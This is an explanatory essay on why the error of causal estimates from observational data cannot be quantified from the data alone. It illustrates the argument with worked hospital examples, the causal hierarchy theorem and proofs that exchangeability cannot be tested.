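# Why the accuracy of causal estimates cannot be quantified from observational data alone

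## Causal estimates and why checking them differs from checking predictions

A causal estimate is a number for how much a treatment, policy or habit changes an outcome, such as how many deaths a drug prevents or how many more people find work because of a training course. The most trusted estimates come from randomised experiments, in which researchers assign the treatment at random. For many questions an experiment would be unethical, too slow or impossible, so researchers use observational data, such as hospital records and insurance claims. In these data, people's decisions or circumstances determined who got the treatment, rather than random assignment.

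Hernán, Hsu and Healy recount in *A Second Chance to Get Causal Inference Right* (2019) that the founders of modern statistics rejected this second route in the early twentieth century, declaring that statistics could support causal conclusions only from randomised experiments. Many scientists continued to draw causal conclusions from observational data anyway, and by the start of the twenty-first century epidemiologists, economists, statisticians and computer scientists had built a formal theory of how to estimate effects from such data. An analyst can use this theory to work out what to calculate, given certain assumptions, but whether anyone can then measure the error in the result is a separate question.

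### Two questions for one database

Hernán and his co-authors imagine using a large database of health records for two tasks. The first is to predict how likely an infant is to die, given clinical and lifestyle facts collected during the pregnancy. The second is to estimate the causal effect of the mother's smoking during pregnancy on the infant's risk of death.

The prediction requires human expertise only to choose the inputs, the output and the database. After that, it needs a large set of records containing both inputs and outputs, an algorithm that maps inputs to outputs, and a metric for how well the mapping performs. Analysts usually hold some records back so that they can test the algorithm on data it wasn't fitted to. An analyst might fit the algorithm on, say, four fifths of the records and use it to predict a probability of death, p, for each infant in the remaining fifth. The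 records already show whether each of those infants died (y = 1) or lived (y = 0), so the analyst can average (p − y)² over them, or use some other measure of error, and rank rival algorithms by the result without understanding why any of the inputs predicts death. For Google's algorithm for diagnosing diabetic eye disease, the known answers came from 54 ophthalmologists, who had classified more than 120,000 images.

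An earlier version of *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) limited the known accuracy of a prediction to "the studied population". Predictions may well be less accurate at a hospital with different patients, but that hospital can wait to see which infants die and then compute a new accuracy score.

The causal effect of smoking is the infant mortality that would have followed if every woman in the population had smoked during pregnancy, minus the mortality that would have followed if none had. Women who smoke in pregnancy differ from those who do not in how much they drink, what they eat and how easily they can get prenatal care. All of these affect the infant's risk, so a direct comparison of the two groups mixes the effect of smoking with the effects of these other differences. Adjusting for every variable in the database adds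 bias, because some variables, such as birthweight, are themselves affected by smoking. Choosing which variables to adjust for requires knowing what causes what. The analyst cannot use the held-back fifth of the records to check this choice, because each record covers one mother, who either smoked or did not, and one outcome.

### The outcome that nobody observes

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, used the term "fundamental problem of causal inference" for the impossibility of observing the same person, or other unit of study, both with and without a treatment. Because one of the two outcomes is always missing, the treatment's effect on that unit cannot be observed. One of his examples is a fourth-grade pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. A test at the end of the year gives the pupil's score under the new programme, but the score the same pupil would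 have had under the standard programme cannot be observed.

Holland's other example is an apparent exception, in which someone who flicks a light switch seems to know both outcomes, light and dark. He argues that this confidence comes from assumptions about the room and would disappear if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening.

*Causal Inference*, a textbook by Hernán and Robins (2024), includes an invented dataset of twenty members of Zeus's family. It lists whether each would die with a heart transplant and whether each would die without one. Ten would die with it and ten without it, so the transplant has no effect on average, though it would kill six of them and save six others. A researcher would see that thirteen received a transplant, of whom seven died (54 per cent), and that seven went without, of whom three died (43 per cent). The transplant therefore appears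 to raise the risk of death by 11 percentage points.

Anyone with the complete table can find the mistake. Seven of the thirteen would still have died without a transplant, so the entire gap comes from who got the hearts. But that calculation uses outcomes that did not happen. A real dataset on the twenty people would have blanks in twenty of its forty cells, and those are exactly the cells a scorer would need.

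This is why researchers who run contests between causal methods usually have to build a known effect into the data. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) points out that machine learning typically has a correct label to score against. The competitions at the American Causal Inference Conference have instead used partly synthetic data, for which the organisers can know the effect.

*Causal Inference Isn't Special* (Fernández-Loría, 2025) argues that the two tasks do not differ in kind, because both generalise from cases with known outcomes to cases with unknown ones. In causal inference, the unknown cases are people under a treatment they did not receive. This seems right as a description of the structure, and Hernán and his co-authors themselves use the phrase "counterfactual prediction". But causal estimates remain difficult to check, because a forecaster eventually sees the outcomes that were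 unknown, while no one will ever see the pupil's score under the other programme. Fernández-Loría agrees that causal work needs special tools to establish when the generalisation is justified.

### What an analyst has to assume

Holland described two ways around the problem. In a laboratory, a scientist may assume that equipment would respond today as it did yesterday, and use yesterday's reading in place of the missing one. With a large population, a researcher can give up on individual effects and estimate an average effect from different people. Holland stressed that both depend on assumptions that nobody can test.

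The second way is the one that matters for observational data. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) illustrates its terms with a job-training programme. Each person has two *potential outcomes*: Y(1), whether they would find work after taking the course, and Y(0), whether they would find work without it. The *average effect* is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over a stated population, such as all the unemployed adults of one city. Motivated people are more likely to enrol and more likely to find work even without the course. Motivation is therefore a *confounder*, a common cause of treatment and outcome that makes the two correlated even if the course is useless. If nobody measured motivation, it is a hidden confounder.

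To get from the records to the average effect, an analyst normally makes three assumptions:

- *Exchangeability*: among people alike on the measured variables (schooling, age, previous jobs), those who enrolled and those who did not would have fared the same if all had taken the course, and the same if none had.
- *Positivity*: every kind of person in the study had some chance of enrolling and some chance of not enrolling. It fails if the job centre sends every applicant without a school certificate on the course.
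- *Consistency*: the outcome on record for a person who enrolled is that person's Y(1), and for a person who did not, Y(0). This becomes doubtful if "the course" lasts two weeks in one district and six months in another.

If all three hold, we can estimate the average effect by comparing the enrolled with the unenrolled within each group of similar people. We then average the differences, weighting each group by its share of the population. In symbols, with A for enrolment and L for the measured variables, the average effect equals the mean over L of E(Y | A = 1, L) − E(Y | A = 0, L).

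The recipe works on Zeus's family. Twelve of the twenty were in critical condition, and nine of those twelve got a transplant, compared with four of the other eight. Among the critical cases, two thirds died with a transplant and two thirds without. Among the rest, a quarter died either way. Both differences are zero, so the weighted average is zero, which is correct because Hernán and Robins built the example so that only critical condition separates those who got a transplant from those who didn't. If the surgeons had also favoured non-smokers and nobody had recorded smoking, the same arithmetic could have given a wrong answer, and the data would not have revealed the error.

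### Three parts of the error

The distance between an estimate and the true average effect has three parts, and they behave very differently. The estimate differs from the value it would take on average over many samples. That average may differ from the adjusted comparison one would obtain with the whole population and a perfect description of it. And the adjusted comparison may differ from the effect. The total error is the sum of the three:

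estimate − effect = (estimate − its average over samples) + (that average − the adjusted comparison) + (the adjusted comparison − effect)

The first term is sampling error, which comes from observing a limited number of people and shrinks as that number grows. The middle term mostly comes from a badly fitted statistical model. For example, fitting a straight line to a curved relationship biases the estimate, and Dang, Gruber and colleagues (2023) note in *A causal roadmap for generating high-quality real-world evidence* that more data will not reduce that bias. But the curve is in the data, so the analyst can look for it, try more flexible models and compare how well they fit.

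Dang and colleagues call the last term the causal gap. It is zero if the causal assumptions hold, but it can be any size if they fail. They write that for studies of this kind we "can never be certain of the size of the causal gap".

Confounding gets most of the attention, but other problems also contribute to the gap. *The Ideal Trial* (Moreno-Betancur, Wijesuriya and Carlin, 2026) similarly separates causal biases from the problems of small samples and misspecified models. Its example is the effect of breastfeeding on asthma in a Melbourne cohort. The study recruited infants at 11 to 15 months, long after breastfeeding began, enrolled only families with a parent or guardian who could read English, and relied on parents' reports of both breastfeeding and asthma. Each of these can bias the estimate of the effect that families care about. A later analysis of the same cohort, *Roadmap for systematic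 identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* (Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), adds an unmeasured possible confounder, the mother's high blood pressure, and the loss of a substantial number of children from the study before age six.

A 95% confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. If researchers drew sample after sample and computed an interval from each, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the quantity that the procedure estimates. If the model fits badly or the causal assumptions are false, that quantity is not the causal effect. In Zeus's family of twenty people, the unadjusted difference is 11 points, with a standard 95% interval from about −35 to +57 points. This interval is too wide to be of much use, but it includes the true value, zero. If the same percentages had come from 20,000 people, the interval would run from 9.5 to 12.4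 points, and zero would be far outside it.

Hernán and Robins describe this as confidence turning into overconfidence as the study grows, and they report that some statisticians prefer the term "compatibility intervals" for that reason. Experiments do better because random assignment removes confounding by design, leaving chance as the only source of imbalance between the groups at the start. In real trials, some participants still drop out or ignore their assigned treatment, so the last term is not always zero there either.

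### What the claim denies

In the article with the two questions about infant mortality, Hernán and colleagues write that "no algorithm can quantify the accuracy of causal inferences from observational data", because causal conclusions depend on fallible knowledge of how the system works. They add that metrics computed from the data cannot assess the accuracy of a causal estimate, even if the data cover the population of interest and contain no measurement errors. Such data would eliminate sampling error and faulty records, but they would not show what would have happened otherwise.

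The claim is only that total error cannot be measured from the data alone. An analyst can still compute the sampling error and test whether a regression fits. A particular estimate may be exactly right, but nothing calculated from the data alone would show it. The claim also does not imply that observational estimates are worthless or usually wrong. Its proponents want more causal work on observational data, and they recommend sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst calculates how the estimate would change if an assumption failed by a stated amount. They also exempt systems whose rules are fully known. A program that plays Go can work out what would have followed from a different move because the rules of the game determine it, whereas medicine and social policy have no comparable set of known rules.

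Researchers disagree about what could make up for the limits of observational data. Advocates of causal discovery hold that an algorithm can recover causal structure without detailed knowledge of the subject, using a few general principles about how causal relationships appear in data. Others propose to bound the error by calculating the largest and smallest effects that the data and some weak assumptions permit, or how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result away. Bayesian analysts would assign probabilities to the possible biases and report a range that includes them. Another group uses placebo tests, applying the same analysis where they believe the true effect is zero to see whether it wrongly indicates an effect. Still others argue that where observational estimates have matched randomised experiments on the same question, similar methods deserve some trust on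 questions that no experiment has answered.

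## How the same data can arise from different causal effects

Suppose a hospital has records on 2,000 patients with the same disease. Doctors gave 1,000 of them a treatment, and 600 recovered. Of the 1,000 untreated patients, 400 recovered. The records contain no other information about the patients.

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Untreated | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

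The recovery rate is 60 per cent among treated patients and 40 per cent among untreated patients, so a direct comparison gives an estimated average treatment effect of +20 percentage points. Whether this estimate is right depends on how the doctors chose whom to treat and what would have happened to each patient under the other choice, neither of which is in the database.

### Three worlds behind one table

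In World 1 there is no confounder. The doctors' choices did not depend on how ill anyone was, so the two groups had the same chance of recovery at the start. If everyone had taken the treatment, 60 per cent would have recovered, and if nobody had, 40 per cent would have. The effect is +20 points, exactly as estimated.

In World 2 the treatment has no effect. Half the patients have mild disease and half have severe disease, but nobody recorded which. Doctors treated 700 of the 1,000 mild cases and 300 of the 1,000 severe ones. With or without treatment, 75 per cent of mild cases and 25 per cent of severe cases recover. So 600 of the 1,000 treated patients recover (525 mild and 75 severe), compared with 400 of the 1,000 untreated patients (225 mild and 175 severe). The estimate is therefore 20 percentage points too high.

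In World 3 the treatment is harmful, but the doctors favoured mild cases even more strongly, treating 800 of them and 200 of the severe ones. Mild patients recover 70 per cent of the time with the treatment and 80 per cent without it. For severe patients the rates are 20 and 30 per cent. So 560 + 40 = 600 treated patients recover, and 160 + 240 = 400 untreated patients do. The treatment lowers the recovery rate by 10 points in both groups, so the estimate of a 20-point gain is 30 points too high.

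| | Recovery if all treated | Recovery if none treated | True effect | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 60% | 40% | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| World 2 | 50% | 50% | 0 | +20 | 20 |
| World 3 | 45% | 55% | −10 | +20 | 30 |

The standard error of the 20-point estimate is the square root of (0.6 × 0.4)/1,000 + (0.4 × 0.6)/1,000, which is about 0.022, or 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 16 to 24 points. The formula doesn't depend on why the doctors treated some patients and not others, so analysts in all three worlds get the same narrow interval.

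That holds for every other number one could compute from the data. The odds ratio is 2.25 in each world, a regression fits equally well, and an algorithm that predicts recovery from treatment is equally accurate on records the analyst held back. A formula that takes the data and returns the error of the estimate would also give the same answer in all three worlds. Since the correct answers are 0, 20 and 30, it must be wrong in at least two of them.

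Samples vary by chance, but even an unusual one cannot show which of the three worlds it came from. In each world, a randomly chosen patient has a 30 per cent chance of being treated and recovering, a 20 per cent chance of being treated and not recovering, a 20 per cent chance of being untreated and recovering, and a 30 per cent chance of being untreated and not recovering. Any particular set of 2,000 records is therefore equally probable in all three worlds.

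### Adding a third column

If the hospital had recorded severity, an analyst could have adjusted for it, as with critical condition in Zeus's family. The adjusted estimate would be zero in World 2 and −10 in World 3, so recording the right variable can distinguish these three worlds. But the analyst has to know to adjust for severity and assume that there are no other hidden confounders.

A third column does not carry a label explaining its causal role. D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett (2023), in *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem*, built four datasets of 100 points each to show students this. Each contains an exposure X, an outcome Y and a third measured variable Z:

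- In the first, X and Y both affect Z, which makes Z a *collider*.
- In the second, Z affects both X and Y, so Z is a confounder.
- In the third, X affects Z and Z affects Y, so Z is a *mediator*, a step on the way from cause to outcome.
- In the fourth, Z affects neither, but one hidden factor drives both Z and X and another drives both Z and Y. Statisticians call the resulting problem M-bias.

In all four datasets, a straight line fitted to X and Y has a slope of 1, and the correlation between X and Z is 0.7. The full effect of X on Y is 0.5 in the second dataset and 1 in the others. Adjusting for Z changes the estimates to 0.55, 0.50, 0.00 and 0.88 respectively, so adjustment gives the correct full effect only in the second dataset, where Z is a confounder.

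The adjusted estimates differ across the four datasets, but these differences do little to show which estimate is correct. The unadjusted estimate is 1 whether Z is a collider or a confounder, and adjusting for Z changes it to 0.55 with the collider and 0.50 with the confounder. The unadjusted estimate is correct for the collider, and the adjusted estimate is correct for the confounder. A model that treats Z as a confounder could even reproduce all the averages and correlations in the collider data exactly, but the effect in that model would be 0.55, while the true effect is 1.

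D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues suggest asking subject experts first and, failing that, looking at when each variable was measured. Adjusting only for a version of Z measured before the exposure gives the right answer in three of their four cases. It fails for M-bias, where the estimate stays at 0.88, although several statisticians think pure M-bias is rare. Measurement dates are useful outside knowledge and easy to get, but they would not help in the hospital example, because the treatment comes before the recovery in all three worlds.

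### The causal hierarchy theorem

Like the hospital table, most observational data do not determine the causal effect. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved this in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Their result, the causal hierarchy theorem, builds on the "ladder of causation" that the computer scientist Judea Pearl described.

The theorem concerns *structural causal models*. Such a model has a rule for each observed variable that sets its value from other observed variables and from background factors outside the model. It also has a probability distribution for the background factors. In World 3, severity is a background factor. The rule for treatment takes severity and chance as inputs, and the rule for recovery takes severity, treatment and chance. To work out what would happen if everyone took the treatment, one replaces the rule for treatment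 with "always treat", leaves the rest of the model unchanged and counts the recoveries.

Every such model answers questions of three kinds, which Bareinboim and colleagues call layers. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, illustrate them with diet and body mass index (BMI):

- *Layer 1, seeing*: how likely is a given BMI among people who follow a diet of their own accord? In symbols, P(y | x).
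- *Layer 2, doing*: how likely would it be if someone assigned people to that diet? This is P(y | do(x)), and the average effect of a treatment belongs here.
- *Layer 3, imagining*: how likely would it have been under this diet among people who would naturally have followed a different one?

Even unlimited observational data supply only the first layer. Bareinboim and colleagues say that a model's higher layer *collapses* to a lower one if every other model that matches that model on the lower layer also matches it on the higher. If doing collapsed to seeing, enough observational data would determine all the causal effects. The theorem states that collapse almost never happens, in the sense that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of a collapse between any two layers.

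The word "almost" is needed only for the step from doing to imagining. If everyone who is treated recovers and no one else does, for instance, experiments can determine what would have happened to each person, but usually they can't. A perfect experiment on Zeus's family would find no average effect, but it would not show whether the transplant killed some people and saved as many others or made no difference to anyone. The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions, because for every model there is another with the same observed distribution and different effects.

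### Why there is always another model

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives a two-step proof, and both steps can be applied to the hospital table.

In one model that reproduces the table, each patient has a sealed ticket printed with the treatment and outcome they will get. There are 600 tickets that read "treated, recovers", 400 that read "treated, does not recover", 400 that read "untreated, recovers" and 600 that read "untreated, does not recover". If a doctor overrode the ticket and treated a patient whose ticket reads "untreated, does not recover", the patient would still not recover, because the printed outcome occurs whatever the treatment. The treatment effect in this model is therefore zero. The same construction works for a database with any number of columns, because the entire row can be printed on the ticket.

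In the second move, we add the line "without treatment, would not have recovered" to the 600 tickets of patients who took the treatment and recovered. All 600 took the treatment, so nobody observes what would have happened without it, and the table is unchanged. With these tickets, 1,000 of the 2,000 patients would recover if everyone took the treatment and 400 would if nobody did, so the effect is now +30 percentage points. The true effect cannot be both 0 and +30, so at least one of the two ticket models fits the data but has an effect different from the true one.

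The method also works with more natural stories than the sealed tickets. One example in Bareinboim and colleagues is a drug for a disease that some people naturally resist. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with hypertension, which in this invented population occurs only in resistant people. About 74 per cent of those who take the drug survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who don't. But 25 per cent would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did.

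The same paper builds a rival model by changing the rule for survival. Survival now depends on the background factors that led the doctors to prescribe the drug, not on the drug itself. Each patient has the same hypertension, prescription and outcome as before, so the data are identical, but the drug has no effect on anyone. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the argument to repeated decisions by showing that a system which changes after every action also has a rival model with the same observed behaviour but different responses to intervention.

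### A real effect with no association

Unlike the cases so far, an example from Bareinboim and colleagues has no association in the data. Two fair coins stand for background factors. In one model, the first coin determines whether a patient gets the treatment and the second determines whether the patient recovers. The treatment therefore has no effect, and every combination of treatment and recovery has probability 1/4, so the two are unassociated.

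In the other model, patients get the treatment when the two coins match, and they recover if the first coin is heads. The exception is patients with tails then heads, who would recover only with the treatment.

| First coin | Second coin | Gets treatment | Recovers | Would recover if treated | Would recover if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | Tails | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tails | Heads | No | No | Yes | No |
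| Heads | Tails | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heads | Heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each row has probability 1/4, so the observed data split evenly over the four combinations, just as in the model where treatment does nothing. Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated. Yet treating everyone would raise recovery from 1/2 to 3/4. The patients whom the treatment would help never get it, because their coins don't match. An analyst with a million records would report an effect very close to zero with a very narrow interval, and the estimate would be off by 25 percentage points.

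An experiment would distinguish these two models, but it would not answer every question about a particular patient. In another model from Bareinboim and colleagues, a treated patient recovers if the second coin is heads, and an untreated patient recovers if it is tails. An experiment would find half the patients in each group recovering, the same result as in the model where treatment is useless. But in this model, a patient who took the treatment and died would certainly have survived without it, whereas in the model with the useless treatment, the same patient would have died anyway.

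### Assumptions can bridge the layers

Observational research can still support causal conclusions, given suitable assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues write in a footnote that the theorem is "not to be understood as a general impossibility result for causal inferences". It rules out inferring the effects of interventions from observational data without assumptions, and much of their chapter is about how assumptions make such inferences possible.

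Their main tool is a *causal diagram*, a drawing with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Most of the diagram's assumptions are in its missing arrows, each of which rules out a direct effect. If the diagram is right and no two observed variables share a hidden cause, data on all its variables determine the effect of any intervention. When there are hidden common causes, only some effects can be computed from the data. Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for manipulating expressions with do(x), helps determine which. Researchers who try to learn parts of the diagram from data rely on other assumptions, about how causes show up in associations.

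In the hospital example, a causal diagram in which severity is the only common cause of treatment and recovery would justify the adjusted estimates, provided someone had recorded severity. The accuracy of those estimates would depend on whether the diagram is correct, which the table cannot establish.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the rival model is believable. For seat belts and deaths in crashes, a sealed-ticket model is absurd. We can reasonably reject it because of what we know from physics and medicine, but that knowledge isn't in a two-column table of crashes. For a new drug whose prescribers had their own reasons for choosing who got it, it is much harder to dismiss a model like World 2, in which milder cases got the drug more often.

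### Why a larger sample does not help

The hospital might respond to the uncertainty by collecting more records. If the recovery rates stay at 60 and 40 per cent and half the patients get the treatment, the interval behaves as follows:

| Patients | 95% interval (points) | Contains +20 (World 1) | Contains 0 (World 2) | Contains −10 (World 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −10.4 to 50.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
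| 200 | 6.4 to 33.6 | Yes | No | No |
| 2,000 | 15.7 to 24.3 | Yes | No | No |
| 200,000 | 19.6 to 20.4 | Yes | No | No |

With 40 patients, the interval covers the true effect in all three worlds. With 200, it excludes the true effect in Worlds 2 and 3, where the bias stays at 20 and 30 points at every sample size in the table. Each new record has the same probability in every world, so adding patients doesn't help tell the worlds apart. Bareinboim and colleagues note that more computing power doesn't help either.

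In a small simulation in *Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025), increasing the sample to 50 data points narrowed the intervals substantially, but the estimates remained well away from the true effect when the omitted variable had a strong influence.

Ramos (2026), in *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding*, considers what happens when researchers collect data on more variables as well as more people. The database omits the true cause of the outcome but contains many of that cause's other effects. For instance, it might record how many lighters people own but not whether they smoke. Lighters don't cause lung cancer, but people who own several get it more often. In Ramos's setup, a researcher tests each recorded variable for an association with the outcome and, assuming no hidden confounding,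 interprets any significant association as causal. As the sample grows, the probability that the researcher declares a proxy like lighter ownership to be a cause tends to 1.

The proof is short and relies only on the fact that a good test will detect any real association given a large enough sample. Suppose 12 per cent of people with the proxy have the disease, compared with 10 per cent of people without the proxy. A study of 200 people, split evenly between the two groups, will find a significant difference about 7 per cent of the time, while a study of 20,000 will find one more than 99 per cent of the time. Repeating the study doesn't help, because the association is real and will probably turn up again. Ramos distinguishes this from the familiar problem of researchers who run many tests and report the ones that were significant by chance, since those findings tend to vanish when the study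 is repeated.

Ramos concedes that it is "overly pessimistic" to assume the true cause can never be observed, and does not present the theorem as a new result about which effects can be computed. A more careful researcher than the imagined one might combine many proxies to reconstruct part of the missing cause and adjust for it, but would first have to decide that they were proxies and not causes.

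*The Certainty Bound* (2026) calculates how little evidence a positive result may then provide. If 10 of 100 causal hypotheses are true, very large randomised trials that test each at the 5 per cent level would give positive results for the 10 true ones and, by chance, for about 4.5 of the 90 false ones, so roughly 69 per cent of the positive results would be correct. The paper's corresponding figure for observational studies is 10 per cent in the worst case, where persistent confounding in the direction of the test affects every hypothesis. With enough data, all 90 false hypotheses then come out significant too, so a positive result leaves a hypothesis exactly as likely as it was before the study.

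Small estimated effects are the easiest to explain by confounding. Large databases are attractive partly because they can detect small differences, but a modest amount of leftover confounding would also produce a small difference. *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes* (2026) works through a study with an estimated effect of 4 percentage points that hidden bias could fairly easily explain, and states that repeating the study with more people "would not help much".

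Sample size still matters. *Sample size and power calculations for causal inference of observational studies* (2025) responds to Hernán's argument that reducing confounding matters more than having enough statistical power. It accepts that confounding is central but points out that recruiting patients with a rare disease takes time and money, so someone planning such a study still has to know how many patients are enough for a usable estimate. In World 1, where the doctors' choices had nothing to do with prognosis, going from 40 patients to 2,000 turns a nearly useless interval into an informative and correct one. But the patients' records do not show whether the hospital is in World 1. According to Ramos, running the analysis does not make the assumptions any more or less reasonable.

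## What exchangeability claims and why data cannot verify it

An average treatment effect compares two recovery rates: the rate if everyone took the treatment and the rate if nobody did. A hospital's records contain only part of each. Write A = 1 for patients who got the treatment, A = 0 for the others, and Y = 1 for recovery. P stands for a share of the patients and E for an average. The first rate is then

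E[Y(1)] = P(A = 1) × E[Y | A = 1] + P(A = 0) × E[Y(1) | A = 0]

For the hospital with 2,000 patients, the records supply the first three quantities on the right. Half the patients were treated, 60 per cent of those recovered, and the other half were untreated. The last quantity is the share of untreated patients who would have recovered with the treatment. None of them received it, so any figure from 0 to 100 per cent fits the records.

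Exchangeability supplies the figure. It says that the untreated would have done as well with the treatment as the treated did, which here means 60 per cent. In the same way, it says that 40 per cent of the treated would have recovered without the treatment. The true figures in the three worlds behind the hospital's table are different:

| | Untreated patients who would have recovered with treatment | Treated patients who would have recovered without it |
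|---|---|---|
| Exchangeability assumes | 60% | 40% |
| World 1 | 60% | 40% |
| World 2 | 40% | 60% |
| World 3 | 30% | 70% |

In World 3, each assumed figure is wrong by 30 points. Each group makes up half the population, so each mistake contributes 15 points to the estimate's 30-point error.

### The adjustment formula

If the records include other variables L, such as severity, an analyst can assume instead that treated and untreated patients are exchangeable among those with the same value of L. This is usually easier to believe. For patients with L = l, the first rate splits as before:

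E[Y(1) | L = l] = P(A = 1 | L = l) × E[Y | A = 1, L = l] + P(A = 0 | L = l) × E[Y(1) | A = 0, L = l]

Exchangeability replaces the last term with E[Y | A = 1, L = l]. The two shares add up to one, so the right-hand side reduces to the recovery rate among treated patients with that value of L. Averaging over the groups, each weighted by its share of the population, gives

E[Y(1)] = Σ P(L = l) × E[Y | A = 1, L = l]

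The same steps give E[Y(0)]. Subtracting it from E[Y(1)] gives the adjustment formula, the weighted average that gave the right answer for Zeus's family.

The formula requires an unobserved figure for each value of L, instead of a single figure for all the untreated, and a hidden confounder could make every one of them wrong. Imbens and Xu (2025) write in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* that if exchangeability fails, the adjusted difference "may have little substantive relevance", however precisely it is estimated.

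The assumption has several names because several fields arrived at it. In 1981 Lindley and Novick took the word "exchangeability" from Bayesian statistics, where it refers to a judgement that individuals are alike for the purpose at hand. They showed that nobody can make this judgement from a table of counts alone, because the same counts led to opposite recommendations depending on whether the third variable was a patient's sex or a plant's height. Imbens and Xu trace the version that economists use to Donald Rubin's "ignorable treatment assignment" of 1978. Rosenbaum and Rubin showed in 1983 that if exchangeability holds given the measured variables, it also holds given the *propensity score* alone, which is a person's probability of treatment given those variables. Greenland and Robins brought the idea into epidemiology in 1986, defining confounding as a lack of exchangeability between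 exposed and unexposed people.

### Why no dataset can contradict exchangeability

Exchangeability fails in Worlds 2 and 3, but their records look the same as those in World 1, so data cannot confirm that it holds. Gill, van der Laan and Robins (1997), in *Coarsening at random*, proved a result that also largely rules out using data to detect when it fails.

Gill and colleagues studied data that narrow down a true value without revealing it. For a hospital patient, the true value is a pair of potential outcomes, one with treatment and one without. The record "treated, recovered" leaves two possibilities: the treatment saved the patient, or the patient would have recovered anyway. *Coarsening at random* (CAR) means that a given record is equally likely under every true value compatible with it. When people either get a treatment or don't, this amounts to exchangeability. Under the slogan "CAR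 is everything", Gill and colleagues showed that if there are finitely many possible values, the assumption places no restriction on the distribution of the observed data.

Chen and Xie (2025), in *Local Overidentification and Efficiency Gains in Modern Causal Inference and Data Combination*, give a short proof for treatment effects. Applied to World 3, it builds an artificial population in three steps:

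1. Give each artificial patient a 60 per cent chance of recovering with the treatment, the rate among the real treated patients, and a separate 40 per cent chance of recovering without it.
2. Toss a fair coin to decide who gets the treatment, ignoring both potential outcomes.
3. Record the treatment and the outcome that goes with it.

The artificial records have the same distribution as the real ones, and exchangeability holds because a coin flip determined the treatment. The same steps work within each group of similar patients if the hospital has also measured other variables, and they work for doses and continuous outcomes too. Every observed distribution could therefore have come from at least one exchangeable population.

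This rules out a useful statistical test of exchangeability. Suppose a test wrongly rejects exchangeability at most 5 per cent of the time when it is true. Data from World 3 have the same distribution as data from the artificial population, so the test will also reject at most 5 per cent of the time in World 3. It is therefore no better at detecting a failure of exchangeability there than rejecting at random 5 per cent of the time.

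Many other assumptions are also compatible with any dataset. Robins (2015), in *Non-ignorable Missing Data*, describes a family of them that differ in one number, which measures how strongly the chance of observing an outcome depends on the outcome itself. Exchangeability sets this number to zero. Every value fits every dataset, but different values give different estimates. The data therefore provide no reason to prefer zero, though people who know how the doctors chose might have one.

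Cator (2004), in *On the Testability of the CAR Assumption*, disproved the conjecture that the 1997 result extends to every kind of incomplete data. In Cator's main example, each person visits a doctor once during a year, and the record shows only the date and whether the person already has a certain disease. Coarsening at random then means that the timing of the visit is unrelated to when the disease began. If so, the share of people who visit in the first half of the year and are ill, multiplied by the share who visit in the second half and are healthy, cannot exceed 1/16. Shares of 30 and 40 per cent would give 0.12 and contradict the assumption. Because the disease has a single date of onset, a pattern of ill early visitors and healthy late ones suggests that illness prompted people to go sooner. Even here, Cator notes, data can sometimes reject the assumption but never verify it. For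 ordinary treatment data, where the outcome is on record, Chen and Xie's construction shows that the data cannot even reject the assumption.

Exchangeability becomes testable when an analyst combines it with other assumptions. *Using Experiments to Correct for Selection in Observational Studies* (2020) considers adding a randomised experiment that measured a short-term outcome. If similar people in the two studies would respond alike, and both studies are free of hidden confounding, then people with the same treatment and the same measured characteristics should have the same short-term results in both. A mismatch shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but it doesn't show which one. Placebo tests also rely on an added assumption, that the true effect on some outcome is zero. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) says such exercises "assess" exchangeability and reserves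 "test" for formal statistical testing.

### What data can show about the other assumptions

Positivity is the easiest assumption to check. An analyst can count the treated and untreated people in each group or, when there are many variables, compare the estimated propensity scores of the two groups. Imbens and Xu describe a case with an obvious problem. Men in an American job-training programme of the 1970s had earned about $3,000 on average in 1975, while the men in two comparison samples drawn from surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000. Analysts often respond by dropping people who have no counterpart in the other group, but the estimate may then describe a narrower population. When a small group contains no treated people, the analyst cannot tell whether this is due to chance or because such people are never treated. If doctors treat 5 per cent of patients of a certain kind, there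 is a 54 per cent chance that a sample of 12 such patients will include nobody who was treated.

Consistency is doubtful when one label covers different treatments, like the job-training courses of different lengths. In an example from the lecture notes *Chapter 9 Causal assumptions*, losing the same amount of weight with a drug or through exercise may lead to different risks of a heart attack. An analyst can compare the two methods if the records distinguish them, although different kinds of people may have chosen each. With records of weight alone, the analyst can't tell that two methods were used.

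The analysis also assumes *no interference*, which means that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Vaccines are the standard exception. Suppose 20 per cent of a town would catch a disease if nobody had the vaccine. With 90 per cent of people vaccinated, the disease spreads so little that 1 per cent of the vaccinated and 2 per cent of the unvaccinated catch it. A comparison within the town gives a benefit of one percentage point, although vaccination has prevented nearly all the cases. Data from many towns could show infections falling as coverage rises, but towns with high coverage may differ in other ways, so this comparison assumes exchangeability between towns. Statisticians often combine consistency and no interference under the name SUTVA, the stable unit treatment value assumption. *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026) reports Spiegelman's view that valid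 causal estimates mostly do not need SUTVA.

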